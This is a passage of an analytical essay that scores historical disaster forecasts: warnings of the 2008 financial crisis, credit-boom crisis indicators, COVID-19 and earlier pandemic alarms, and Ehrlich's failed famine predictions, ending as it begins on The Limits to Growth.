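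Much of this happened in 2007 and 2008. The insurance company AIG needed a government rescue because it had sold the kind of guarantees Rajan described, in its case on mortgage bonds. But he spoke only of a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", and said nobody would know whether his worries were serious until something tested the system. In the full paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005), he judged that the changes in finance had, on balance, made the world much better off. Even so, Kohn (2005) objected in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, defending what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", a trust in private interest and technological change that he attributed to Alan Greenspan, head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Rajan's warning can't be counted as a correct prediction, because he gave a small probability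 and no date, but a regulator who took it seriously would have examined the right risks.

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist, published *Irrational Exuberance*, a book about the bubble in share prices, just before the bubble burst in 2000. In the preface to the 2005 edition, he wrote that further rises in share and house prices could "eventually" lead to larger falls, a loss of confidence among consumers and businesses, and another recession, possibly worldwide. He said this was not inevitable but was a much more serious risk than most people acknowledged. In August 2006, he and Karl Case saw a significant risk of falling house prices, more defaults, "serious trouble in financial markets" and a recession that might come earlier than most people thought. Shiller named the right market and was close to right about the severity of the crisis, but he gave no probability. His timing was hardly more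 specific than Rajan's, so Bezemer seems to have applied his rule about timing unevenly.

Godley, of the Levy Economics Institute in New York State, was more specific. He had argued since 2000 that rising household debt was sustaining American growth and could not do so for long. In 2006 he and Gennaro Zezza predicted a "growth recession" before 2010, in which the economy would grow too slowly to keep unemployment from rising. Early in 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, projected average growth of 2.85% a year until 2010. Godley and his colleagues called this "wildly implausible", because households would have had to keep borrowing more while their homes lost value. In April 2007 they predicted that growth would slow almost to zero by 2008 and then recover toward 3% in 2009 and 2010. They correctly predicted the cause and start of the slump but greatly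 underestimated its depth. They had expected households to spend less, but the run on the banks did much more damage on top of that.

Nouriel Roubini, of New York University, made the boldest and best-known warning. In an August 2006 article quoted in LA Indymedia's *Warnings of a US recession and global slowdown* (2006), he predicted that the housing slowdown, oil prices and interest rates would push the United States into recession. He put the probability above 70% in a blog post that Salon's *Econoblogger of doom* (2006) describes, and he expected the recession to start "probably in November or December", according to The New York Sun's *Frightening Talk of a Monster Recession* (2006). The US economy was still growing at about 2% in October 2007, according to Roubini's own review of his forecasts, reposted in Wenxuecity's *Revisiting Predictions Made a Year Ago* (2007). The recession started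 that December, a year later than he had expected.

Roubini owes much of his fame to a talk at the IMF on September 7, 2006. According to a 2008 newspaper profile reposted on The Mail Archive, he told the audience that the housing bust could cripple or destroy hedge funds, investment banks, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But The Unassuming Economist's *The Return of Dr. Doom* calls the speech "often misreported" and quotes its closing summary, which is about American consumers and a recession "by next year". There he also said that other countries would suffer but probably escape an outright recession, which turned out to be wrong. A week before the talk, he had written that subprime lenders' troubles might be an early sign of wider distress among mortgage lenders, so he did foresee part of the banking crisis.

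He returned to the IMF in September 2007 and argued that house prices would fall by 15% or more within two years (IMF, *The Risk of a U.S. Hard Landing*, 2007). He also predicted that insolvency would spread through the whole financial system. Both forecasts were good, but credit markets had already begun to seize up that summer. In the profile reposted in Apolyton's *Doom and Gloom*, the IMF economist who invited him recalled that he had sounded like "a madman in 2006" and was "a prophet when he returned in 2007".

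Roubini's critics in 2006 had sensible arguments. The economics blogger skirchner (2006) complained that Roubini had "all bases covered" for anything that might go wrong anywhere. In October, *Debunking Nouriel Roubini on UK, Australian and NZ Housing* (skirchner 2006) quoted Roubini's colleague Felix Salmon, who had looked at the previous decade's housing bubbles around the world and could hardly find one that had ended in a hard landing. This was an argument from the base rate of disasters, but ten years was too short a period for it because several of those bubbles had not burst yet.

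### The dollar crisis that economists expected

Many prominent economists in the mid-2000s were worried about a different disaster, a collapse of the dollar. The United States imported far more than it exported, and China and other countries covered the difference by lending it money. The economists feared that if the lending stopped, the dollar would plunge and American interest rates would jump. Roubini himself warned in 2005, with the economist Brad Setser, that this might happen that year or the next. Paul Krugman also expected the dollar to fall sharply, and Schiff advised his clients to move their money out of dollars. In the autumn of 2008 the dollar rose instead, because frightened investors everywhere wanted to own US government bonds.

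In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, the historian Adam Tooze explains why economists expected a dollar crisis instead of a banking crisis. They focused on the balance of payments between countries, and China, with its controlled currency and strong state, fitted their theories well. They paid less attention to what banks owned and owed. A European bank could borrow a billion dollars in New York and spend it on American mortgage bonds without changing the balance between Europe and the United States, yet it would be in serious trouble if its lenders wanted their money back. People who predicted a dollar crisis were right that trouble was coming, but anyone who acted on their prediction and sold dollars in the summer of 2008 would have lost money within months.

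### What the forecasters predicted next

Roubini's next major forecast was very accurate. In 2008, while the White House budget director was saying the country had avoided a recession, Roubini predicted one that would last 18 months and be the worst since the Great Depression. It lasted exactly 18 months, from December 2007 to June 2009. His later warnings are harder to score. In August 2012 he said in NPR's *Dr Doom Takes a Look at the Economy* (2012) that too much austerity in the next year or two risked another recession. The government raised taxes and cut spending in 2013, but the next recession didn't come until 2020, with the pandemic. This doesn't show that he was wrong, because he had warned only of a risk and hadn't said how much austerity would be too much.

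Keen did worse. He qualified for Bezemer's list by predicting a recession in Australia, which he said in December 2006 might already have begun. To show that Keen had been right, Bezemer cited forecasts by the IMF and Australia's central bank that output would shrink in 2009. But output grew that year, and Australia had no recession until 2020, so one of Bezemer's twelve successes was a false alarm.

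Fabius Maximus' blog post *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession* reviews the articles Keen offered as evidence. One, from February 2009, warned that the world faced a "full-blown depression", but the world economy began to recover within months. Keen had also predicted a housing crisis in Australia that did not happen. He replied that, unlike the many others who complained about debt, he had a mathematical model of how it causes slumps. A reader's comment quotes the announcement of a prize for the economist who gave the first and clearest warning of the crisis. More than 2,500 people voted, most of them economists, and Keen won with 1,152 votes, over twice as many as the runner-up, Roubini.

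The others made fewer later predictions that can be checked. Richebächer died in August 2007, two weeks after the credit crisis began. Rajan has continued to warn of turmoil, as in *The Fundamental Problems Of The Financial Crisis Are Still With Us* in Finanz und Wirtschaft, but too generally to test. Two or three careers are little evidence, though Keen's record fits a finding by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang that forecasters who correctly predict extreme events tend to be less accurate overall.

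### Sixty-two missed recessions

Most professional forecasters made the opposite mistake. Ahir and Loungani (2014) checked the recessions of 2008 to 2012 against Consensus Forecasts, which averages the predictions of prominent economists for each country. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell from one calendar year to the next. The average forecast had not predicted any of the 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. For the 2009 recessions, that was September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers failed. An average can hide a few pessimists who were right.

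After that experience, forecasters predicted eight recessions for 2010, of which three happened, and then missed most of the recessions of 2011 and 2012. Governments and international organizations did no better. Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor at the Federal Reserve, said in March 2007 that the damage from subprime mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". An, Jalles and Loungani found much the same in a longer count of 153 recessions, so the failure was not peculiar to this crisis.

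Ahir and Loungani suggest several reasons why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack the information to predict them, or they may be slow to change their minds. They revise their forecasts every month, but by too little. In rich countries, output fell by about 1.5% on average in recessions that came with a banking crisis, yet even in December of the recession year forecasters expected a much smaller fall. Incentives may matter too, because economists may lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by correctly predicting one. The reverse is probably true for an outsider such as Roubini, so bank economists are likely to give too few warnings and independent commentators too many.

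### Credit booms as a warning sign

Nobody has a complete list of the warnings that commentators gave before 2008 and before crises that never happened. But many of these warnings rested on the idea that debt-fueled booms end badly, which researchers can turn into a fixed rule and apply to every country and year. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) does this for 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It tests the view, quoted from the former Treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Timothy Geithner, that nobody can reliably predict financial crises.

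"Predictable Financial Crises" placed a country in a "red zone" if, over the previous three years, its debt had grown faster relative to the size of its economy than in 80% of the cases in the data, and its asset prices had risen faster than in two-thirds of them. The paper did this separately for households, using house prices, and for businesses, using share prices. It then measured how often a banking crisis began within the next three years.

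In normal times, when neither debt nor prices were growing unusually fast, the chance of a crisis was about 7%. It was 37% in the household red zone and 45% in the business red zone. Countries were in both zones in 19 cases, and a crisis followed in 15 of them. Fast debt growth alone was a much weaker predictor. The researchers also tried a looser "yellow zone", which required debt growth only in the top 40% and price growth in the top two-thirds. The table counts a warning when either households or businesses were in the zone.

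| | Red zone | Yellow zone |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings (one per country per year) | 170 | 515 |
| Hits | 61 | 103 |
| False alarms | 109 | 412 |
| Precision of warnings | 36% | 20% |
| Hit rate | 32 of 50 crises (64%) | 41 of 50 crises (82%) |
| False-alarm rate | 21% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 3 | about 1.4 |

Hits outnumber crises because a country often spent several years in the zone before a single crisis. The red zone had better precision than Finley's tornado forecasts, which were right 28% of the time, but its likelihood ratio was much lower than their 21. Financial crises are more common than tornadoes were in his districts, so a weaker signal can still mean that a crisis is fairly likely.

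Nearly two-thirds of the red-zone warnings were false alarms, but some were only early. The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and Greenwood and colleagues date its crisis to 2007. The warnings for 2002 and 2003 count as false because the crisis did not begin within three years, though they were about the same housing boom. Baker, who first wrote about the housing bubble in 2002, would fail the same test. Other false alarms may have been self-defeating predictions, if governments reined in lending in time.

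After accounting for how many other countries were in the red zone, Greenwood and colleagues estimated that the chance of an American crisis within three years rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. On this evidence, someone in 2006 should have thought a banking crisis about as likely as not. That is far more alarming than anything the official forecasters were publishing, but much less certain than Richebächer's claim in August 2006 that a recession and a fall in asset prices were "inevitable".

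The researchers designed their rule after 2008, so hindsight may have helped them. To test this, they used only data from before 2000. The result for businesses hardly changed and the result for households became stronger. Both weakened somewhat when the researchers also set the thresholds from the earlier data. Other economists had linked crises to rapid growth in credit and asset prices as early as 2002, so the idea did not depend on hindsight.

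The rule still missed 18 of the 50 crises. Nine of those were outside even the yellow zone, and seven of the nine came soon after an earlier crisis, when there had been no time for another boom. Germany had a crisis in 2008, after a third of the countries in the study had entered the red zone, though Germany itself was nowhere near it in 2007.

Greenwood and colleagues conclude that governments should act on such warnings unless they think false alarms are extremely costly compared with missed crises. As tentative evidence that false alarms cost little, they note that economies grew at about their usual rate in the three years after one. But that growth followed booms that happened not to end in a crisis. It does not measure what governments would have lost by raising interest rates or restricting loans on all 109 occasions.

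## COVID-19: decades of warnings and the first ten weeks

COVID-19 broke out in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and first called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11. Governments have reported about 7 million deaths. The WHO estimates that there were about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 alone, including unreported and indirect deaths.

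People get credit for two different kinds of COVID-19 prediction. Some warned years ahead that a pandemic would come, without knowing when or which virus would cause it. Others used early reports from China in the first ten weeks of 2020 to judge how far this virus would spread. That was much harder in February 2020 than giving a long-range warning with no deadline, which is easy to get right. When researchers later checked experts' forecasts, most had been too low.

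### Warnings before the virus appeared

The most specific early warning came from research on SARS, a lung disease that broke out in southern China in late 2002. It infected 8,096 people and killed 774 before health workers stopped it in July 2003. Its cause was a new coronavirus, and researchers soon found close relatives of it in horseshoe bats. *Review of Bats and SARS* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2006) raised the possibility of future outbreaks from other bat coronaviruses. A longer review of SARS research in 2007 called the combination of two conditions a "time bomb". Bats harbored a large reservoir of SARS-like viruses, and people in southern China ate exotic mammals, which traders kept in crowded cages where a virus could pass from one species to another and then to humans.

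They had named the family of virus, the animal, the trade and the region, but had given no date, probability or death toll. The pandemic began twelve years later in central China. They were right about the cause if the virus reached people through the wildlife trade. If it escaped from a laboratory, the "time bomb" was the wrong explanation, although they had also said that new viruses might emerge from laboratories. The bet between Rees and Pinker also depends on where the virus came from. In the winter of 2023–24, the forecasting company Good Judgment was still polling its superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, on how the pandemic had started (*Superforecasting COVID Origins*, 2024).

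Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave the most famous warning in a 2015 TED talk (Gates 2015). He said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war. This claim compared the likelihood of two disasters, so decades without either would not have refuted it. Gates also described a virus whose carriers feel well enough to board a plane while they are infectious. COVID-19 had this trait, which is a large part of why it was harder to stop than SARS. But his model was a repeat of the 1918 influenza, with over 30 million deaths, and he gave no year or probability. His 10 million threshold is also hard to apply, because COVID-19 passed it on the WHO's estimate but not on the official count.

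In February 2018 the WHO put "Disease X" on its list of diseases that most urgently needed research. The name stood for the possibility that a germ not yet known to make people ill could cause a serious international epidemic, according to CNN's *World Health Organization gets ready for 'Disease X'* (2018). COVID-19 fits that description, but so would almost any new disease. The list, which PreventionWeb reproduces, also named the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS, Ebola, Zika and several others, so it was almost certain to include the next epidemic. The WHO chose diseases that could cause an emergency and had no effective drugs or vaccines, rather than trying to forecast the next epidemic, and it included Disease X to argue for research that would help against many diseases at once.

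The next warning came in September 2019, three months before the first known cases. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* described "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The Board, a panel of political leaders and health officials convened by the WHO and the World Bank, based these figures on the 1918 influenza, which it said killed up to 50 million people when the world had a quarter of today's population. Scaling that toll to today's population would give up to 200 million deaths, so the Board's lower figure presumably assumes that people today are healthier or better cared for.

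The Board did not say when the pandemic would come or how likely it was. The only deadlines it set were for governments to finish various preparations by September 2020. It was thinking mainly of influenza. At the launch, the head of the WHO said that the next influenza pandemic was "a matter of when, not whether", and that this was not a new message (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019). The Board's best prediction was the less dramatic one that the great majority of national health systems could not cope with a large influx of patients with a contagious and deadly respiratory infection.

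In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum held an exercise called Event 201. Fifteen people from business, government and public health had to respond to a fictional coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people in 18 months. The blog Avian Flu Diary (2019) copied out the scenario on October 20, so the record predates the outbreak. *CAPS*, a fact sheet for the exercise (Adalja and Warmbrod, 2019), described the fictional disease in detail.

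| | Event 201 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | New coronavirus related to SARS | New coronavirus related to SARS |
| Route to humans | From bats to pigs to farmers | Disputed |
| Starting place | Pig farms in Brazil | Wuhan, China |
| People infected by each patient | 1.74 | 2 to 2.5 (early estimate) |
| Share who die | 7% of cases | About 1% of infections (early estimate) |
| Deaths | 65 million in 18 months | 3.5 million reported in the first 72 weeks |

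The match on the type of virus led many people to ask whether the organizers had predicted the outbreak. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), published on January 24, said they had not and that their imaginary virus was not similar to the real one. Eric Toner, who directed the exercise, called its model "relatively crude" in Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News from a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* (2020) and said its errors grew very large as the scenario went on.

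The coincidence is also less striking because the center had already run exercises on pandemic influenza, a smallpox release and, in 2018, a genetically altered Nipah virus. After SARS and MERS, a coronavirus was an obvious choice for the next exercise. Planners who regularly run exercises on plausible pathogens have a fair chance of picking the right one shortly before an outbreak.

### Forecasts from January to March 2020

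By mid-February 2020, China had reported tens of thousands of cases, but American doctors had found only a few dozen at home. On February 18, the medical journal *JAMA* released a podcast whose title called that winter's influenza "More Serious Than Coronavirus in the US". An infographic making the same comparison followed a week later, according to KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus Until It Was Too Late*. The title was true at the time, since influenza had killed thousands of Americans that winter and the coronavirus none that anyone knew of. But the comparison was badly misleading for people deciding whether to prepare, who needed to know how the two diseases would compare in April.

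Paul Offit, who had led the development of a rotavirus vaccine, said on television on March 2 that he couldn't imagine the coronavirus causing "even one-tenth of the damage" that influenza does every year in the United States, and that he expected it to fade in the summer. Influenza kills about 36,000 Americans in an average year, so a tenth would be about 3,600. The reported COVID-19 toll for 2020 was 336,802, more than ninety times as many. The medical historian Howard Markel was more cautious, writing that the virus might turn out to be neither highly contagious nor very deadly. His statement can't be scored as a forecast because he gave no probability.

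Comparisons with influenza failed because they used the number of people already ill. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month, so a few dozen cases can become tens of thousands before most people notice.

Professional forecasters did little better. According to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, superforecasters on February 20 gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later, and it did. On the scale from 0 to 1 used for Russell's forecast, where lower is better, their forecast scores 0.94. One failure is weak evidence about their calibration, though. Investors were also slow to react. The stock market reached a record high on February 12 and did not plunge until the last week of the month.

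*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) contains the most complete record of what specialists thought. Every week for 13 weeks, starting on February 18, 2020, McAndrew and Reich surveyed scientists who model infectious disease. In total 41 scientists took part, usually about 19 at a time. They predicted how many cases the United States would have confirmed by the following Sunday, and McAndrew and Reich averaged their answers. In the first four surveys the combined forecast was 51% too low on average, although it looked only a few days ahead. In the remaining nine the average error was 2.5%.

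The same specialists also predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. Their combined forecasts between March 16 and May 4 ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, well short of the actual number but far closer than Offit's. They acknowledged their uncertainty, giving a 45% chance on March 16 of more than 250,000 deaths, and all five of their ranges included the true figure. But the ranges were very wide, with one starting at 6,000 deaths and another ending at 1.7 million, so they were of little use for hospital planning.

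British experts also underestimated the pandemic. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020 to predict its effects by the end of the year. The experts were more accurate than even the most numerate members of the public, but their predictions were still much too low. A British survey in March, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found the same pattern among health workers and other people.

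Several people foresaw hundreds of thousands of American deaths, mostly by simple multiplication. In February, James Lawler, an infectious-disease doctor, told hospital managers in a private webinar that 480,000 Americans could die. In early March the columnist Justin Fox, who had no training in epidemiology, used an estimate that the virus killed 1% of the people it infected, about ten times the rate for influenza. As Fox (2023) recalls, he multiplied the 61,099 American deaths from the bad influenza season of 2017–18 by five and by ten to get a range of 300,000 to 600,000. On March 3, three writers at the blog The Incidental Economist published a range of 133,000 to 1 million, based on different guesses about how many people would catch the virus and how many of those would die. In an interview with Bergen (2020) on March 11, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm predicted deaths "far surpassing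 any severe influenza season".

How accurate these forecasts look depends on when one checks them. In January 2021, when the toll was 425,000, Good Morning America's *Doctor who correctly predicted COVID-19 death toll in US reflects on pandemic* (2021) declared Lawler right. Fox's range was also correct after a year. But the reported toll passed 1 million in May 2022. By then the same three bloggers' worst case had proved too low, and The Incidental Economist's *One Million Dead* admits that their prediction was wrong. Lawler was further off, since he had predicted less than half that many deaths. None of these forecasters deserves much blame, because all of them were right about the size of the danger at a time when it mattered. But a predicted death toll without a deadline will often match the true count at some point, and a journalist who writes at that point will conclude that the forecaster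 was right.

Some forecasts from that spring were too high. In March, Imperial College London projected that about 2.2 million Americans would die if people didn't change their behavior and governments did nothing. Reason's *The Worst-Case COVID-19 Predictions Turned Out To Be Wrong* counts this as a failure, along with the most optimistic forecasts. But people stayed home and governments closed schools and businesses, so nobody can check the projection directly. Keynes's forecasts of what full reparations would do to Germany can't be checked directly either, because Germany never paid in full. The Imperial projection may still have been too high. The failed forecasts of hospital demand, many of them collected by Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), are better evidence of exaggeration. In California, one analysis from March 17 implied that at least 1.2 million adults would need hospital care,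 and the governor said the state was short of 50,000 beds. A month later, COVID-19 patients occupied fewer than two in ten intensive-care beds. But it was too early to judge a forecast for the whole epidemic, and California had ordered its residents to stay home after the forecast was made. Ioannidis had himself erred in the other direction in March, when he suggested that the virus might kill about 10,000 Americans if 1% of them caught it.

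### Four earlier alarms

Many of the people who had to judge the news from Wuhan remembered earlier outbreaks that had killed far fewer people than experts feared.

| Alarm | Deaths feared | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | 1 million in the United States | 1 |
| Bird flu, 2005 | 5 to 150 million worldwide | About 450 confirmed from 2003 to 2019 |
| Swine flu, 2009 | Up to 65,000 in Britain | 457 in Britain |
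| Ebola, 2014 | Roughly 1 million in Liberia and Sierra Leone, from up to 1.4 million cases | More than 11,300 in West Africa |

In early 1976 an influenza virus that seemed related to the one from 1918 infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The scientists advising the US government thought a pandemic was possible, but the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The virus never spread beyond the base, and officials stopped the program in December after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The European Environment Agency later counted the episode among the few genuine false alarms it found.

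The scientists' warning was reasonable. If there was even a 5% chance of a pandemic that would have killed a million people, the expected loss was 50,000 lives, which easily justified making a vaccine. But Mathews was wrong to present a possibility as a projection, and the government should not have started vaccinating people before the virus had appeared anywhere else. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, argued for stockpiling the doses and waiting, which would have given most of the protection without the paralysis.

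In 2005 the warnings were about H5N1, a bird flu that killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but almost never passed from one person to another. David Nabarro, the United Nations official coordinating the response, said that a pandemic could kill between 5 and 150 million people. The WHO quickly stressed a lower planning figure of 2 to 7.4 million. Osterholm, who was right about COVID-19, had calculated that a virus like the one from 1918 could kill 180 to 360 million. All these estimates depended on the virus starting to spread among people. It did not, so they were never tested, but a range as wide as Nabarro's, with no probability attached, gave governments very little information. H5N1 is still a danger, since it has spread to American dairy cattle.

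The experts who expected the 2009 swine flu to become a pandemic were right, but they were wrong about how deadly it might be. The British figure of 65,000 deaths was officially a worst case for planners, but much of the public took it for a forecast, as had happened with the Air Staff's bombing estimates. Researchers later estimated that the pandemic killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide, a toll comparable to that of seasonal influenza.

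Ebola is the best candidate for a self-defeating prediction. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015, if nothing changed. At the fatality rate of about 70% doctors were then seeing, nearly a million people would have died. The CDC also calculated that the epidemic would start to die out if about 70% of patients were in places where they could not infect others. Health workers and frightened communities then did much of what was needed, and the whole epidemic killed just over 11,300 people, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Gates also credited the health workers, but he pointed out that Ebola does not spread through the air and that most patients are bedridden by the time they are contagious. A projection that extended the summer's growth was likely to be too high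 even if foreign governments had ignored it.

I count none of these alarms as a plain hit for the disaster described, and only the 1976 one as a plain error.

Yet ignoring these alarms would have been a mistake, because nobody could know at the start how far each disease would spread. If officials raise alarms early enough to be useful, most will be false. The harm comes after the scare passes. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board complained of "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend money during a scare and then forget about the threat.

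With COVID-19 included, one alarm in five was followed by deaths in the millions. These five are only the famous alarms, so the figure doesn't measure how often pandemic warnings come true. The list also omits pandemics that no one had warned of, such as HIV, which spread for years before anyone knew it existed and has killed more than 40 million people.

### How often pandemics come

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated the base rate of large epidemics from 395 outbreaks between 1600 and 1945. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and modern drugs changed the course of later epidemics, and they left out COVID-19, so it did not inflate their result. For each epidemic with a known death toll, they calculated its intensity by dividing the deaths by the world's population and by the number of years the epidemic lasted.

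In the upper part of the intensity range, the chance that an epidemic exceeds a given intensity is roughly proportional to that intensity raised to the power −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Marani and colleagues combined this curve with the number of new outbreaks per year from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how often an epidemic of each intensity should now occur.

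By mid-2021 COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year according to official counts. An epidemic at least that intense should come about once every 59 years. But lockdowns and other measures had held the number down, and most of the historical epidemics had met much weaker resistance. If COVID-19 would otherwise have killed eight times as many people, the top of the range in one set of models, the interval becomes 209 years. These intervals imply the following chances of at least one such epidemic:

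| Period | As deadly as COVID-19's official count | Eight times as deadly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 16% | 5% |
| 30 years | 40% | 13% |
| 100 years | 82% | 38% |

The WHO's higher estimate of the deaths would put the interval in between, at roughly a century. Marani and colleagues estimate that the interval for an epidemic like the 1918 influenza has lengthened from 91 years when it struck to 400 years today. This seems to conflict with the Board's statement in 2019 that the chances of a global pandemic were growing, but they could both be right if new diseases are now passing from animals to people more often. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the 38% in the table would become 76%.

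Milder pandemics are more common. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about once every 25 years. Using the higher figure, a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 had perhaps a 40% chance of happening within Gates's "next few decades", even before taking his reasons into account.

The warning that "a pandemic is coming" was almost useless for predicting when one would start. Health officials repeated it every year, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and hearing it in September 2019 gave nobody a reason to think a pandemic was more likely that winter than in any other. The researchers who studied SARS gave more useful warnings, because they said which viruses to watch and where. Lawler and Fox's warnings were more useful still, because they distinguished one dangerous outbreak from the many that fade.

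The general warning was much more useful as a reason to prepare. The World Bank estimated that a repeat of the 1918 influenza would cost the world economy $3 trillion. Even if the chance of that were only one in 400 each year, the expected loss would be $7.5 billion a year, not counting the value of the lives lost. The Board was asking governments for $100 million a year for the WHO's emergency fund.

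## Famine and nuclear war: predictions that have not come true

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. Since 1945, other well-known writers and scholars have predicted a nuclear war that would end civilization. Neither disaster has happened, but the predictions failed in different ways. Events have contradicted both Ehrlich's dates and his explanation of how population growth would lead to famine. A nuclear war could still happen, because nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear weapons. The fact that no nuclear war has happened since 1945 refutes people who were sure one would come soon, but it is much weaker evidence against people who thought one somewhat likely.

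### Ehrlich's famines

Until 1968 Ehrlich was a Stanford entomologist little known outside his field, according to Smithsonian Magazine. His book, a cheap paperback, eventually sold millions of copies. In the prologue to the first edition, quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), he wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over, that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s, that no crash program could save them, and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". This prediction is easy to score because Ehrlich named the event, its size, its cause and the decade, and made clear how sure he was.

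In the revised edition of 1971, three years after the first, he extended the period of the deaths from the 1970s to "the 1970s and 1980s". He wrote that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s. According to Retro Report, he forecast that 65 million of the dead would be Americans and that India was essentially doomed.

Famines did kill a few million people in the 1970s, most of them in Bangladesh and Cambodia, though estimates vary widely. The Ethiopian famine of 1983–85 killed between 400,000 and 1 million people. The total for the two decades is still far below 100 million. The world's death rate also fell, from about 13 per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to about 9 by 1990.

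Ehrlich got the direction of the death rate wrong, and that is a fairer test of his prediction than his figure of ten million deaths a year. The figure could be correct if it includes every child who died of an infection that a well-fed child would have survived, and Ehrlich himself pointed out that starving people usually die of some disease. But he also cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year when he wrote, so reaching ten million would have required no new disaster.

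### Why the famines did not come

Ehrlich was roughly right about population growth. He expected the world's population to double in about 35 years, and it took a little over 40. He was wrong that poor countries showed "no sign" of moving to smaller families, but birth rates fell too slowly to explain why the famines he predicted for the 1970s never happened.

Ehrlich's main mistake was about food. In 1966, after bad harvests, the world had 2% less food per person than the year before, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. In 1967 food per person almost returned to its 1964 level. Ehrlich treated the 1966 shortage as the trend and attributed the 1967 recovery to lucky weather. He knew about the Green Revolution, the spread of new wheat and rice varieties that yield much more grain when farmers give them fertilizer and water, but he thought it could give the world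 "only a decade or two" of extra time at best. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972. Forty years after Ehrlich's book, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, put the rise in world food production per person at 26.5% in *The Real Population Bomb*.

More importantly, the institute notes that none of the famines since 1968 happened because world food production fell behind population. The Indian economist Amartya Sen explained in 1981 how people can starve when there is enough food. A flood or a jump in prices can leave farm laborers without the money to buy food, as in Bangladesh in 1974, when the country had more food per person than in the years just before. Wars and governments cause other famines by cutting people off from food.

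Ehrlich knew some of this evidence. He wrote that rich countries had grown more grain in 1968 than they could sell and had deliberately grown less in 1969, while hungry people elsewhere could not afford the surplus. He saw this as a reflection on the world's morals, but it was also a sign that people were hungry because of poverty rather than a shortage of food.

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been basically wrong. In 2009 he and his wife, Anne Ehrlich, wrote that the book had been too optimistic, and that critics had mistaken its imaginary scenarios for forecasts. The book does contain scenarios, but the prologue isn't one of them. He also can't claim that his warning prevented the famines, since he had said they would come whatever anyone did. An op-ed in Pessimists Archive (2023) reports that at 90 he still thought his only error was in the dates. The revised edition's deadline was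 the end of 1989. The op-ed also quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people conclude that "maybe it didn't end because that reason was wrong".

The false alarm did some harm. India sterilized about 8 million people in 1976–77, many of them under pressure, and the belief that famine was otherwise certain made such measures easier to defend. Pessimists Archive blames ideas like Ehrlich's for the forced sterilizations and for China's one-child policy, but this overstates his influence. Indian officials had worried about population since the 1950s, and the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the Chinese policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had met European researchers working on mathematical models of population.

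### What *The Limits to Growth* predicted

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted something slower and less definite than Ehrlich's book did, though the two often appear together on lists of failed prophecies. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Donella and Dennis Meadows, wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, businessmen and officials. They built a computer model, World3, that linked population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

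In the model's "standard run", people keep behaving much as they did before 1970. Industry uses up the richest ores, so mining takes a growing share of investment, leaving less for replacing worn-out machines and supplying farms. Output per person peaks early in the twenty-first century and then falls, food becomes scarce, and some decades later the population shrinks because more people die. When the team doubled the supply of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. The team avoided a collapse only in runs that combined better technology with limits on births and industrial growth.

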